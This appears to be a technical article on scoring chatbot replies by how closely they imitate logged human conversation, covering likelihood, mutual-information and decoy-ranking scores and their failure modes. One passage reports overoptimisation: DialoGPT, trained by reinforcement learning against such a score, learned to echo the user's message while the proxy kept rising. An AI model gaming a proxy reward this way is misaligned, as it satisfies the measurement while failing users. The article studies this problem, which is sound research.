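# Imitating logged human conversation as a proxy reward for dialogue systems

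## Conversation logs, reply predictors and reward models

Imitating logged conversation is a way to train or steer dialogue systems, programs that converse with people. A developer trains a model on records of real conversations and treats resemblance to what people said in them as the measure of a good reply. This resemblance is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the developer optimises in place of the intended objective, which for most dialogue systems is a reply that is useful, true and safe. No one has a formula for that objective, but a model can score any reply's resemblance in a fraction of a second.

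Throughout, $x$ stands for the context, meaning the conversation so far, and $y$ for the reply, the next message.

### What a log contains

A log is a record of real conversations between people, or between people and a system. It includes at least the text, sender and position of each message.

Forum threads supplied much of the early training data. A thread branches when a post gets more than one reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built the training data for *DialoGPT* from threads on the forum site Reddit, treating every path from an opening post to a final reply as one conversation. Threads from 2005 to 2017 gave them 147 million conversations and 1.8 billion words. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, did much the same with public social media posts for Google's chatbot Meena and ended with 867 million context-reply pairs. Both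 teams filtered heavily, removing offensive messages and messages with web links. Zhang and colleagues also removed replies made up almost entirely of stock phrases, so the data already reflected a judgment about which replies deserve copying.

Chat rooms are messier because several conversations run through one channel at once. For *Discord Unveiled*, Aquino, Bento and colleagues (2025) gathered 2.05 billion public messages by 4.74 million users of the chat platform Discord. Each record has the text, a pseudonym for the author, the channel, the time, a flag for automated accounts and any reactions from other users. Turning such a stream into pairs requires working out who is talking to whom. For *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015) did this with public chat rooms where volunteers help users of the Ubuntu operating system. They reduced every message to its time, sender,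 recipient and text, and identified the recipient by looking for a username in the message, usually as its first word. This produced 930,000 two-person dialogues averaging just under eight turns.

Support transcripts of this kind are closer than forum banter to what an assistant's designer wants, but few are public. According to *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015), most of the largest collections belong to companies that, for privacy reasons, never release them.

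Since 2023 researchers have also had logs of people talking to AI assistants. The best known is WildChat, a set of conversations with ChatGPT. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that its first million conversations came from users who opted in between April 2023 and May 2024. A later release has 3.2 million conversations and excludes 1.54 million toxic ones. Each entry contains an identifier, the model's name and a list of turns. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) counts 18.4% of the conversations as being about code. People write only half of a log like this, so a model that learns to predict the assistant's turns is copying another model. Training on the person's turns instead produces a user simulator.

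Logs are also repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) started with about a million English conversations from the larger WildChat release and kept only 248,000 after filtering for recurring phrases. A model trained on an unfiltered log gives each message weight in proportion to how often it appears. These logs also don't record whether the advice worked.

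### How a reply predictor learns

A reply predictor estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability that a person would send reply $y$ in context $x$. The first step in training one is to cut conversations into examples. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) splits each dialogue at every turn, so a dialogue of $n$ turns gives $n-1$ examples. In each example, one message is the reply and everything before it is the context. The paper's 11,118 training dialogues became 76,052 examples.

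The model then handles the reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For a reply of $T$ tokens,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, which over $M$ examples is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1}).$$

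The inner sum is the loss that *Language Model as an Annotator* (2021) gives for DialoGPT. It depends only on the probability the model assigned to each token the person wrote. A token assigned a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token assigned one in a hundred adds 4.6.

It follows what a perfect predictor would be. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the frequency with which people send reply $y$ in context $x$. With unlimited data, the average loss in that context is

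$$H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}.$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how varied people's replies are, and training cannot change it. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the human frequencies, so a predictor that minimises the loss reproduces the good and bad habits of the people in the log in proportion to how often they appear. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, class next-token training as behaviour cloning, the robotics term for copying recorded actions by supervised learning. They apply the label both to pre-training on large bodies of text and to later fine-tuning on example replies.

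Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Meena's best version reached a perplexity of 10.2, roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among ten tokens from its vocabulary of 8,000. Gandhi and colleagues instead report that fine-tuning a small open model on human dialogue raised the average log-probability of the real reply from −3.56 to −1.72.

### What a reward model is for

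A reward model gives a reply a score, $r(x, y)$. Developers use the score to improve a policy, the system that writes the replies, which can be modeled as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$. The standard reward model today is a preference model, which learns from people's judgments of which of two replies is better.

The simplest way to apply a reward model is best-of-N. The policy writes $N$ replies to the same context, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, but each answer takes $N$ times as much computation to generate. This selection can move the output only a limited distance from the original policy. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) cites an upper bound of $\log N - (N-1)/N$ on the KL divergence between the selected replies and the policy's ordinary ones. For $N = 20$ the bound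 is about 2.05, and each doubling of $N$ adds less than 0.7.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy instead. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring replies more probable. In most versions for language models the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and the training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x, y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

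Developers add the penalty because they do not fully trust the reward. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the optimisation needs restraint because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective".

The best policy under this objective has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. Fix the context, and add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

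$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0,$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

The optimal policy is thus the starting policy with each reply's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. If one reply's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. When $\beta$ is small, differences in reward outweigh differences in starting probability. A reply with zero probability under the starting policy still has zero probability under the optimal one, however high its reward.

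All of this needs a source for $r$, and human judgment is expensive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the system with which OpenAI established the current recipe. The team hired about 40 contractors, screened and trained them, and had them rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Logs need no contractors because the next message serves as the label, and hundreds of millions of these messages are available. Lowe and colleagues made this point about the Ubuntu logs in 2015, and researchers still want to avoid annotation. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model from 186,000 WildChat exchanges without any preference pairs, though it judged each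 reply by what the user said next and not by its resemblance to human replies.

### Likely replies and good replies

A reply predictor's training loss measures whether a person would have said a given reply. A designer who uses the predictor as a reward model is substituting that measure for what they want to know, which is whether the reply is good.

To explain why large language models make things up or ignore instructions, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that predicting the next token on a web page "is different from the objective" of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They therefore called the language-modelling objective "misaligned". Their results suggest that the difference is large. Contractors preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a pure text predictor with more than a hundred times as many parameters. The prompts came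 largely from people already using InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the result hardly changed on prompts that people had written for GPT-3.

GPT-3 learned from web text in general, so the comparison is not a direct test of conversation logs. It is not evidence against cross-entropy either, because the first stage of InstructGPT's own training used the same loss on replies that contractors had written to show the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The difference is whose replies the model copies. The contractors were trying to give good answers, while people in a forum thread may have all sorts of aims. A log also has no negative examples. Lambert notes that training on human feedback shows a model which replies to avoid, whereas next-token training treats every logged reply as a target.

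Some evidence favors the method and explains part of its appeal. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena and asked crowd workers whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Versions with lower perplexity did better, and perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in the combined score. This is strong evidence about which predictor makes the better conversationalist, but little evidence about which of two replies from the same predictor is better. They also offer the combined score as a proxy for human likeness, not for usefulness.

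The following example, with invented replies and usefulness scores, illustrates the difference. The log contains five replies to the context "I spilled water on my laptop and it won't start. What should I do?"

| | Reply | Frequency in the log | Usefulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oh no, that sucks | 0.45 | 2 |
| B | Put it in rice | 0.30 | 3 |
| C | Unplug it, don't power it on, let it dry, take it to a repairer | 0.05 | 9 |
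| D | no idea lol | 0.15 | 0 |
| E | Same here, beer, ended up buying a ThinkPad | 0.05 | 1 |

The people in this log are behaving normally, since most people who read about a stranger's wet laptop can offer sympathy but not expertise. The designer wants reply C, which is tied for the rarest in the log.

### Three uses of imitation

Suppose the predictor is perfect, so its probabilities equal the frequencies in the table. A developer can then use it in three ways, which fail in different ways.

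If the predictor writes the replies by sampling, the user gets A 45% of the time and C 5% of the time, and the average usefulness is 2.3, the same as in the log. Sampling would be right for a user simulator, which is meant to say what a person would say.

When the predictor is used to rank replies, it acts as an imitation scorer, a model that ranks replies by how closely they resemble what people in the log said. Choosing the likeliest reply always gives A, with a usefulness of 2, slightly worse than sampling. Meena similarly drew 20 candidates and kept the most probable, which is best-of-N with the predictor as its own reward model. In the laptop case, A will almost certainly be among the 20 draws and be chosen. The low usefulness comes from the scorer, since C appears at least once in 64% of such batches, and a scorer that measured usefulness would raise the average to about 6.8.

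Training against the predictor means using its score as the reward in reinforcement learning. Under the formula for the optimal policy, the share of C rises from 5% to 62% when the reward is usefulness and $\beta = 2$. A reward that tracks how common a reply is shifts the policy toward A instead.

A scorer that works well for ranking replies can still fail as a training reward. To make DialoGPT less bland, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model on the log to predict the context from the reply. A bland reply scores badly because it fits many contexts. They drew 16 candidates for each context and kept the one with the best score. This gave more varied replies, which human judges sometimes preferred to the ones people had written. The team then tried the same score as a reward for reinforcement learning. The score rose steadily, but the system ended up repeating the user's message, since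 no reply makes the context easier to predict. This is overoptimisation, in which the proxy keeps rising while the intended objective stalls or falls. The researchers left training with a constraint on the policy to future work.

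## Scoring a reply by how likely a person was to say it

The simplest imitation scorer is the reply predictor itself, with the log-probability of a reply as its score:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The scorer adds up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens. The last token is usually an end-of-message marker, so the score also reflects how likely a person was to stop there.

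In the laptop example, a perfect predictor gives A ("Oh no, that sucks") a score of −0.80, B ("Put it in rice") −1.20 and D ("no idea lol") −1.90. C, the only reply with good advice, scores −3.00, tied for last with E, the story about beer and a ThinkPad.

### Reply length

No token has a probability above one, so an extra token can never raise the sum of log probabilities. If the predictor gives every token a probability of one half, a 4-token reply scores −2.8 and a 14-token reply −9.7, which makes the short one 1,024 times as likely. This is correct as a probability, since few people will ever type the same 14-token reply, but using it to measure quality penalises replies that are longer because they explain something.

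In the extreme case, the most likely reply is an empty one. Beam search, a common way to look for high-probability text, repeatedly extends a fixed number of partial texts by one token and keeps the most probable results. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) ran it on GPT-2, OpenAI's text predictor, prompting it with the opening of a news story about unicorns. When the search kept 64 or more partial texts, its top result for both model sizes they tried was to end the text immediately after the prompt.

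The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T} \log p(y \mid x).$$

If each word counts as one token, A now scores −0.20 and C −0.21, followed by B at −0.30, E at −0.37 and D at −0.63. C has moved from joint last to a close second, but only because it is 14 words long.

Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens also distorts the score, because a new token raises the average whenever its log-probability is higher than the average so far. For example, a 10-token reply with a total of −10 has an average of −1.0. Adding ten tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 lowers the total to −11.05 but raises the average to −0.55. Padding a reply with predictable text, such as clichés or repeated parts of the reply, therefore improves its score.

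Length-normalised likelihood is also very sensitive to a single unusual word. *RLPR* (2025), which describes a method for training models to reason, compares two three-token answers with token probabilities of (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). They differ only in the first token, perhaps because one uses a rarer synonym. Their length-normalised likelihoods are 0.18 and 0.32. The plain averages of the probabilities, which *RLPR* uses instead, are 0.54 and 0.55.

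### Why bland replies win

Dull replies can still rank first when log-probability is divided by reply length. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and ranked its candidate replies by average log-probability. For "What is your name?", "I don't know" ranked first at −0.91, while "My name is Robert" scored −1.55. "I don't know" also ranked first for "How old are you?", at −0.79 against −1.64 for "Twenty-five". The phrase occurs in 0.45% of the training sentences, but together with three other stock phrases it made up 32% of everything the model generated.

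This happens partly because good replies split their probability among many wordings. Suppose that 90% of people who are asked their name give it, and that their answers are spread evenly over 300 combinations of name and phrasing, so each has a probability of 0.3%. If 1% of people say "I don't know", that reply is more likely than any single real answer, even though real answers together are 90 times as common. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) makes the same point, that dull replies are all dull in a similar way while diverse replies differ from one another.

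Bland replies also benefit from fitting many contexts when the predictor is imperfect. If a model cannot tell 100 contexts apart, it minimises its training loss by predicting the average of what people say across them. A reply that 5% of people use in every context keeps its 5%, while a reply that half of people use in one context and nobody uses in the others drops to 0.5%. A weak predictor is therefore blander than the people it learned from. Better training can fix this, but it doesn't reduce the splitting.

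### The mutual-information score

Li and colleagues proposed subtracting a reply's base rate, $p(y)$, which is how often people send it regardless of context:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

This mutual-information score measures how much more likely the context makes the reply. By Bayes' rule, it equals $\log p(x \mid y) - \log p(x)$. Since $\log p(x)$ is the same for every candidate, the score ranks replies by how likely each one makes the context. The DialoGPT team ranked replies this way, using a second model that predicted the context from the reply.

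The table applies the score to the laptop replies, with invented base rates.

| | Reply | $\log p(y \mid x)$ | Base rate | Mutual-information score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oh no, that sucks | −0.80 | 0.02 | 3.1 | 2 |
| B | Put it in rice | −1.20 | 0.0005 | 6.4 | 3 |
| C | Unplug it, don't power it on… | −3.00 | 0.00001 | 8.5 | 9 |
| D | no idea lol | −1.90 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 0 |
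| E | Same here, beer… | −3.00 | 0.000001 | 10.8 | 1 |

As Li and colleagues intended, the correction moves A and D, which people send in all sorts of conversations, to the bottom. But it ranks E, a useless anecdote, first, ahead of the good advice in C. E is 50,000 times likelier in this context than in general, compared with 5,000 times for C, because hardly anyone mentions beer and a ThinkPad in any other conversation. The score rewards replies that are specific to the context, even if they aren't useful.

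Adjusting the strength of the correction doesn't help in this example. Li and colleagues used a weighted version, $\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$. A scores highest when $\lambda$ is below about 0.11, B between 0.11 and 0.29, and E above that. C never scores highest, because it is exactly as common as E in this context and more common elsewhere.

The subtraction also penalised fluent sentences, because they have high base rates too, and the model began to select ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues limited the penalty to the first few tokens of a reply and added a bonus for length. They also tried generating a long list of candidates by ordinary likelihood and reranking it with a model of $p(x \mid y)$. This kept the replies grammatical, but it could only work if the list already contained something interesting.

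On Twitter conversations, reranking raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words generated from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges compared 1,000 reranked replies with those of the plain likelihood model and preferred the reranked ones by a small but statistically significant margin. But the researchers had told the judges to favour specific replies over generic ones, so the comparison largely tested the quality that the score was designed to increase. Other judges rated the overall quality of the reranked replies at 3.84 out of 5, but did not rate the likelihood model's replies.

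### Smart Reply and "I love you"

Google met the same problem in a commercial product. Smart Reply, launched in November 2015, suggests three short answers to an email, which the user can send with a tap. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to seemingly anything. The engineers concluded that the system was doing what they had trained it to do. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are very common in email, so the model suggested them when it was unsure. They fixed this by normalising each reply's likelihood by its prior probability, which is the idea behind the mutual-information score. Google's product announcement, which has the same title, instead credits the fix to feedback from employees, who had been getting the suggestion at work.

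In *Smart Reply*, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) warn that the most probable reply is not necessarily a good one. Their examples of frequent but unsuitable replies include "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Scoring by likelihood ought to suit Smart Reply, because the system writes on the user's behalf and a good suggestion is close to what the user would have said anyway.

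Normalisation did not solve this, so the team surrounded the likelihood score with other components:

- The model could choose only from a fixed list of replies. The team built the list from frequent sentences grouped by meaning, and human raters checked the groups.
- The system never showed two replies with the same meaning. When the team switched off the diversity component, clicks fell by about 7.5%.
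- The model strongly favoured positive answers. If its top suggestions included a yes and no refusal, a rule replaced the third suggestion with a refusal.
- A separate model decided whether to suggest anything at all, and did so for about 11% of messages.

In the example "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", normalisation alone removed the bare "Yes!" from the top ten replies, but the new top ten were all still ways of accepting.

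Kannan and colleagues also tested how highly the model ranked the reply a person had sent. That reply was among the model's top ten 48% of the time. A baseline that ignored the incoming email and ranked replies by overall frequency did so 32% of the time. Much of a likelihood scorer's accuracy on short emails can therefore come from how common each reply is.

The finished system helped with 10% of replies sent from Google's Inbox app on mobile. This is good evidence that a reply predictor can be useful, but the product relied on people to decide which replies were acceptable.

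### Quality at the highest likelihoods

A system that searches hard for the most probable text can get stuck repeating itself, which is a worse failure than blandness. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages of web text for up to 200 tokens. When the model always took the most probable next token, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Beam search, tracking 16 partial texts at once, produced loops 28.94% of the time, compared with 0.28% for human text.

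The model assigns these loops high probability, so they are not failures of the search. The beam-search text had a perplexity of 1.48, against 12.38 for human text. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase makes the next more probable, so a loop is hard to leave. Under a length-normalised score, every extra round of the loop improves the average.

A model trained to match human text can still give the highest probability to text that people rarely write. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet that sequence will almost certainly never occur. Each sequence with around 60 heads is even less probable, but there are so many of them that the tosses almost always produce one. Human writing likewise mixes predictable words with surprising ones. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious,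 and doubt that larger models trained in the same way would remove the problem.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, argue instead that the likelihood objective itself produces models that give too much probability to repeats and frequent words. They added a training term that lowers the probability of unwanted repetition, and human evaluators preferred the results. Some evidence suggests that the objective is not the whole explanation. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2 without any search, only 0.22% of the continuations ended in loops, slightly fewer than in human text. Loops were rare overall, even though individual loops were among the model's most probable texts.

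Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how quality varies with likelihood across the whole range. They gave a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters the first 20 words of a text and had it write exactly 30 more tokens. They chose 100 continuations with widely varying likelihoods, and 146 crowd workers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09, or a typical token probability of about one in seven, and fell after that. Since every continuation had the same length, a bias towards short text cannot explain the fall.

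For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that repeated the prompt scored higher, at −14. Very improbable continuations were nonsense. Likelihood was therefore informative about quality except among the most probable continuations.

This matters more when selection is stronger. In these experiments less than 0.5% of ordinary samples lay beyond the turning point, so a system that samples once will rarely reach it. With best-of-N, if exactly 0.5% of replies lie in that region, a batch of 20 contains at least one of them 10% of the time and a batch of 400 does so 87% of the time, and a likelihood scorer will always choose one when it is present. Adiwardana and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Meena. Choosing the likeliest of 20 samples raised its combined score for sensible and specific replies by about 10 percentage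 points over a single sample, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20.

Zhang and colleagues tried maximising likelihood only up to the turning point, by discarding every sample above −58.09 and favouring the likelier ones among the rest. In more than 38,000 paired ratings, this method did worse than every standard way of sampling they tested. One reason may be that the turning point differs between prompts. For some prompts the cutoff removed almost nothing, while for others it removed nearly half of the samples and left the worse ones.

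Raters preferred text sampled with a mild bias towards probable tokens at each step to text sampled without one, even when both had the same total likelihood. Total likelihood therefore doesn't account for everything that affects people's preferences. Agreement between raters was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 100 continuations is a small sample for locating a turning point. The general shape of the relationship is better supported than the exact turning point, since research on translation and image captioning had already found that wider beam searches often lower quality.

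### Better predictors and better replies

The best evidence for likelihood is the link Adiwardana and colleagues found between Meena's perplexity and its human ratings. The link was almost as strong for sense and specificity separately as for the two combined. It held both when crowd workers chatted freely with the bot and when they judged its replies to fixed prompts.

But in the same paper, likelihood clearly fails as a reply score. Adiwardana and colleagues asked their best model "Why do you like the ocean?" Beam search returned "Why don't you like the ocean?" and nine other replies, most of them variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Their reported scores ranged from −1.70 to −3.31. Ordinary sampling gave replies about snorkelling, the smell of the sea and growing up in a desert. These were more interesting, but they all scored lower than the dull beam search replies,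 between −12.98 and −17.90.

The two findings are compatible because perplexity compares models on a fixed set of replies that people wrote, while a reply score compares replies under a fixed model. A model with lower perplexity produces samples that resemble human replies more closely. It also ranks replies more accurately by how common they are, since a perfect model's score for a reply is the logarithm of that reply's frequency.

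Perplexity can rank models wrongly when the goal is usefulness. The perfect predictor in the laptop example has a perplexity of 3.7 per reply, and its samples average 2.3 in usefulness. A crude predictor that gives each of the five replies a probability of 20% has a worse perplexity, 5.0, but a higher average usefulness, 3.0, because it produces the expert's advice more often than people do. Meena's evaluation could not have revealed a gap like this because it did not measure usefulness.

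Even within that evaluation, the results depended heavily on what the raters were asked. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers judged none of its replies specific, but they judged 70% sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT. If the researchers had asked only whether replies made sense, the human ratings would have favoured bland replies, just as likelihood does.

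### Likelihood as a reward since 2025

Recent work has revived likelihood as a reward, mostly for mathematical reasoning. One line of research favours answers to which the model already gives high probability. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its target, the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete reply to a power $\alpha$ of at least one and rescales the results to sum to one. This is also what reinforcement learning would produce with likelihood as the reward. Putting $r = \log p(y \mid x)$ and a starting policy of $p$ into the formula for the optimal policy gives

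$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\log p(y \mid x)/\beta\big) = p(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, so that $\alpha = 2$, reply A's share in the laptop example rises from 45% to 63%, and C's falls from 5% to 0.8%.

Results in mathematics have seemed more promising. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) reports that approximately sampling from the power distribution, with no extra training, matched and sometimes beat a model trained with reinforcement learning. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that these sampling methods do not converge to the power distribution and amount to a search guided by likelihood. Training a model to match the distribution directly brought modest gains that varied between models, and sometimes produced replies of degenerate length. Best-of-N did as well or better, which suggests that the benefit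 came from selecting among candidates rather than from matching the power distribution.

Other results support a limited use of likelihood. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested whether likelihood could separate correct from incorrect answers to mathematical and common-sense questions. Very improbable answers were usually wrong, so rejecting them helped. Raising the threshold past a certain level brought no further benefit, and raising it further rejected many correct answers. The researchers recommend using likelihood as a minimum requirement rather than maximising it. For best-of-N selection, *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) found a better signal than likelihood, which was how concentrated the model's probabilities were over the whole vocabulary at each step, regardless of which token it chose.

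Another approach rewards the model for making a known good answer more likely. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) had models write out their reasoning $z$ and then rewarded them with $\log p(y^* \mid x, z)$, where $y^*$ is a reference answer from the training data. The reference stays the same while the reasoning varies, so this avoids the main faults of likelihood as a reply score. A bland answer can't earn a high reward, because the model's own answer isn't scored. Dividing by length doesn't change how attempts at the same question rank, since they share a reference, and only changes how much weight each question carries.

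On mathematics problems with checkable answers, this reward did as well as or better than rewarding correct answers directly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also tested it on long proofs and on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with written responses. Log-probability was the only reward that worked in every setting. Rewards that used the probability without the logarithm failed on long answers, because the model's chance of reproducing a long text exactly is close to zero, so it gets almost no training signal.

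On long answers, however, training with this reward only matched ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers. The models' written reasoning shrank to almost nothing early in training and did not recover, and adding incentives to keep it lowered performance. Without that reasoning, training with the reward does little more than make the reference answer more probable, which supervised fine-tuning already does.

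## Scoring a reply by picking the real one out of a set of decoys

Response selection turns a log into a multiple-choice test. For each context, the right answer is the reply that a person sent in the log, and the other candidates are one or more decoys, usually replies taken at random from other conversations. The model learns to give the real reply the highest score, without having to estimate the probability of a message word by word.

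Lowe and colleagues set this task for the Ubuntu corpus and measured success by Recall@k, the share of test contexts in which the real reply is among the $k$ highest-scoring candidates. With ten candidates, random guessing gives a Recall@1 of 10% and a Recall@5 of 50%. Their best model reached 60.4% and 92.6%. They chose selection partly because there was no satisfactory automatic way to measure the quality of generated replies, and they hoped that progress on selection would eventually improve generation.

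### Two encoders and a loss over the batch

The usual architecture has two encoders, networks that turn a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector. One encodes the context as $h_x$ and the other encodes the reply as $h_y$. The Ubuntu model used the same recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time, for both. A learned formula converted the two vectors into the probability that the pair was genuine. Training used one random decoy for every real reply.

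*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) describes a faster version, a ranker that Google adopted to replace Smart Reply's original reply predictor. Its score is the dot product of the context and reply vectors, $S(x, y) = h_x \cdot h_y$. Because Smart Reply chooses from a fixed list, Google could compute every $h_y$ in advance. Each new email then required one pass through the context encoder and a search for the best-matching reply vectors. The final system took 1% as long as the old one.

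The decoys cost almost nothing either. Training processes a batch of $K$ emails with their real replies, and for each email the other $K - 1$ replies in the batch serve as decoys. The loss is

$$J = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{S(x_i, y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{S(x_i, y_j)}}.$$

The fraction is a softmax, which converts the $K$ scores for an email into probabilities that sum to one. The loss falls as the real reply's probability rises. Henderson and colleagues collected about 300 million email-reply pairs and tested the ranker on picking the real reply out of 100 candidates. It succeeded 48% of the time after training with batches of 25 and 52% with batches of 50. On another version of the data, training with the softmax loss instead of a separate yes-or-no judgment of each pair raised accuracy from 47% to 58%.

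### What a perfect ranker measures

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, a 2018 paper that named this loss InfoNCE, derives its optimum. Suppose the real reply comes from $p(y \mid x)$ and each decoy comes from $p(y)$, the frequency of replies across all contexts. If candidate $y_i$ is the real one, the probability of drawing the whole set is $p(y_i \mid x)$ times the product of $p(y_j)$ over the decoys. Every position is equally likely to hold the real reply, so Bayes' rule gives

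$$P(i \text{ is real} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_K) = \frac{p(y_i \mid x)\prod_{j \neq i} p(y_j)}{\sum_k p(y_k \mid x)\prod_{j \neq k} p(y_j)} = \frac{p(y_i \mid x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_k p(y_k \mid x)/p(y_k)}.$$

The second step divides the top and bottom by the product of all the $p(y_j)$. The loss is lowest when the model's softmax probabilities equal these, which requires

$$S^*(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + c(x),$$

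where $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the context. The perfect ranker therefore computes the mutual-information score, and the number of decoys makes no difference to the optimum.

The free constant cancels when the ranker compares two replies to the same message, but it makes scores from different contexts incomparable, so a developer cannot set one cutoff below which the system should stay silent. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) similarly notes that a model trained this way learns the ratio $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$ only up to a multiplicative constant. The Ubuntu model's yes-or-no loss, with one decoy per real reply, fixes the free constant in the score at zero.

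A perfect ranker also favours specific replies over useful ones, because it computes the mutual-information score. Of the five laptop replies, it would give E, the beer anecdote, a 90% chance of being the real one and C, the expert's advice, a 9% chance.

Smart Reply ran into this preference for specific replies. For the email "Did you manage to print the document?", the ranker suggested "It's printed" and "I have printed it", while users were more likely to choose something like "Yes, I did". Henderson and colleagues traced the problem to the sampling, since common replies appear more often as decoys. They added $\alpha \log p(y)$ to the score, using a language model to estimate $p(y)$. For a perfect ranker the result is

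$$\log p(y \mid x) - (1 - \alpha)\log p(y),$$

the weighted mutual-information score with $\lambda = 1 - \alpha$. The correction raised the rate at which users clicked on a suggestion from 67% to 88% of the old system's rate. Better sampling of the training data and the use of further features of the email, such as its subject line, then brought it to 104%.

The successor to Smart Reply needed a correction towards common replies, whereas Kannan and colleagues had needed to correct the original system away from them. Google tuned the size of the new correction, $\alpha$, in live experiments with users. It could not have determined $\alpha$ from the log alone, since every value is consistent with it.

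### Decoys that are too easy

In practice, a ranker learns only what it needs to beat its decoys, and recognising the topic is usually enough. The ratio $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$ averages one for a random decoy, so in a batch of 50, a real reply with a ratio of 5,000 gets a probability of about 99%, and one with a ratio of 50,000 gets about 99.9%. Neither adds much to the loss, so training does little to teach the model which of the two should rank higher.

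The Ubuntu results already showed that topic alone is often enough to identify the real reply. Lowe and colleagues included a baseline called TF-IDF, which compares the words in the context with those in the reply, giving rare words more weight. It picked the real reply from ten candidates 41.0% of the time, slightly more often than a simple recurrent network (40.3%).

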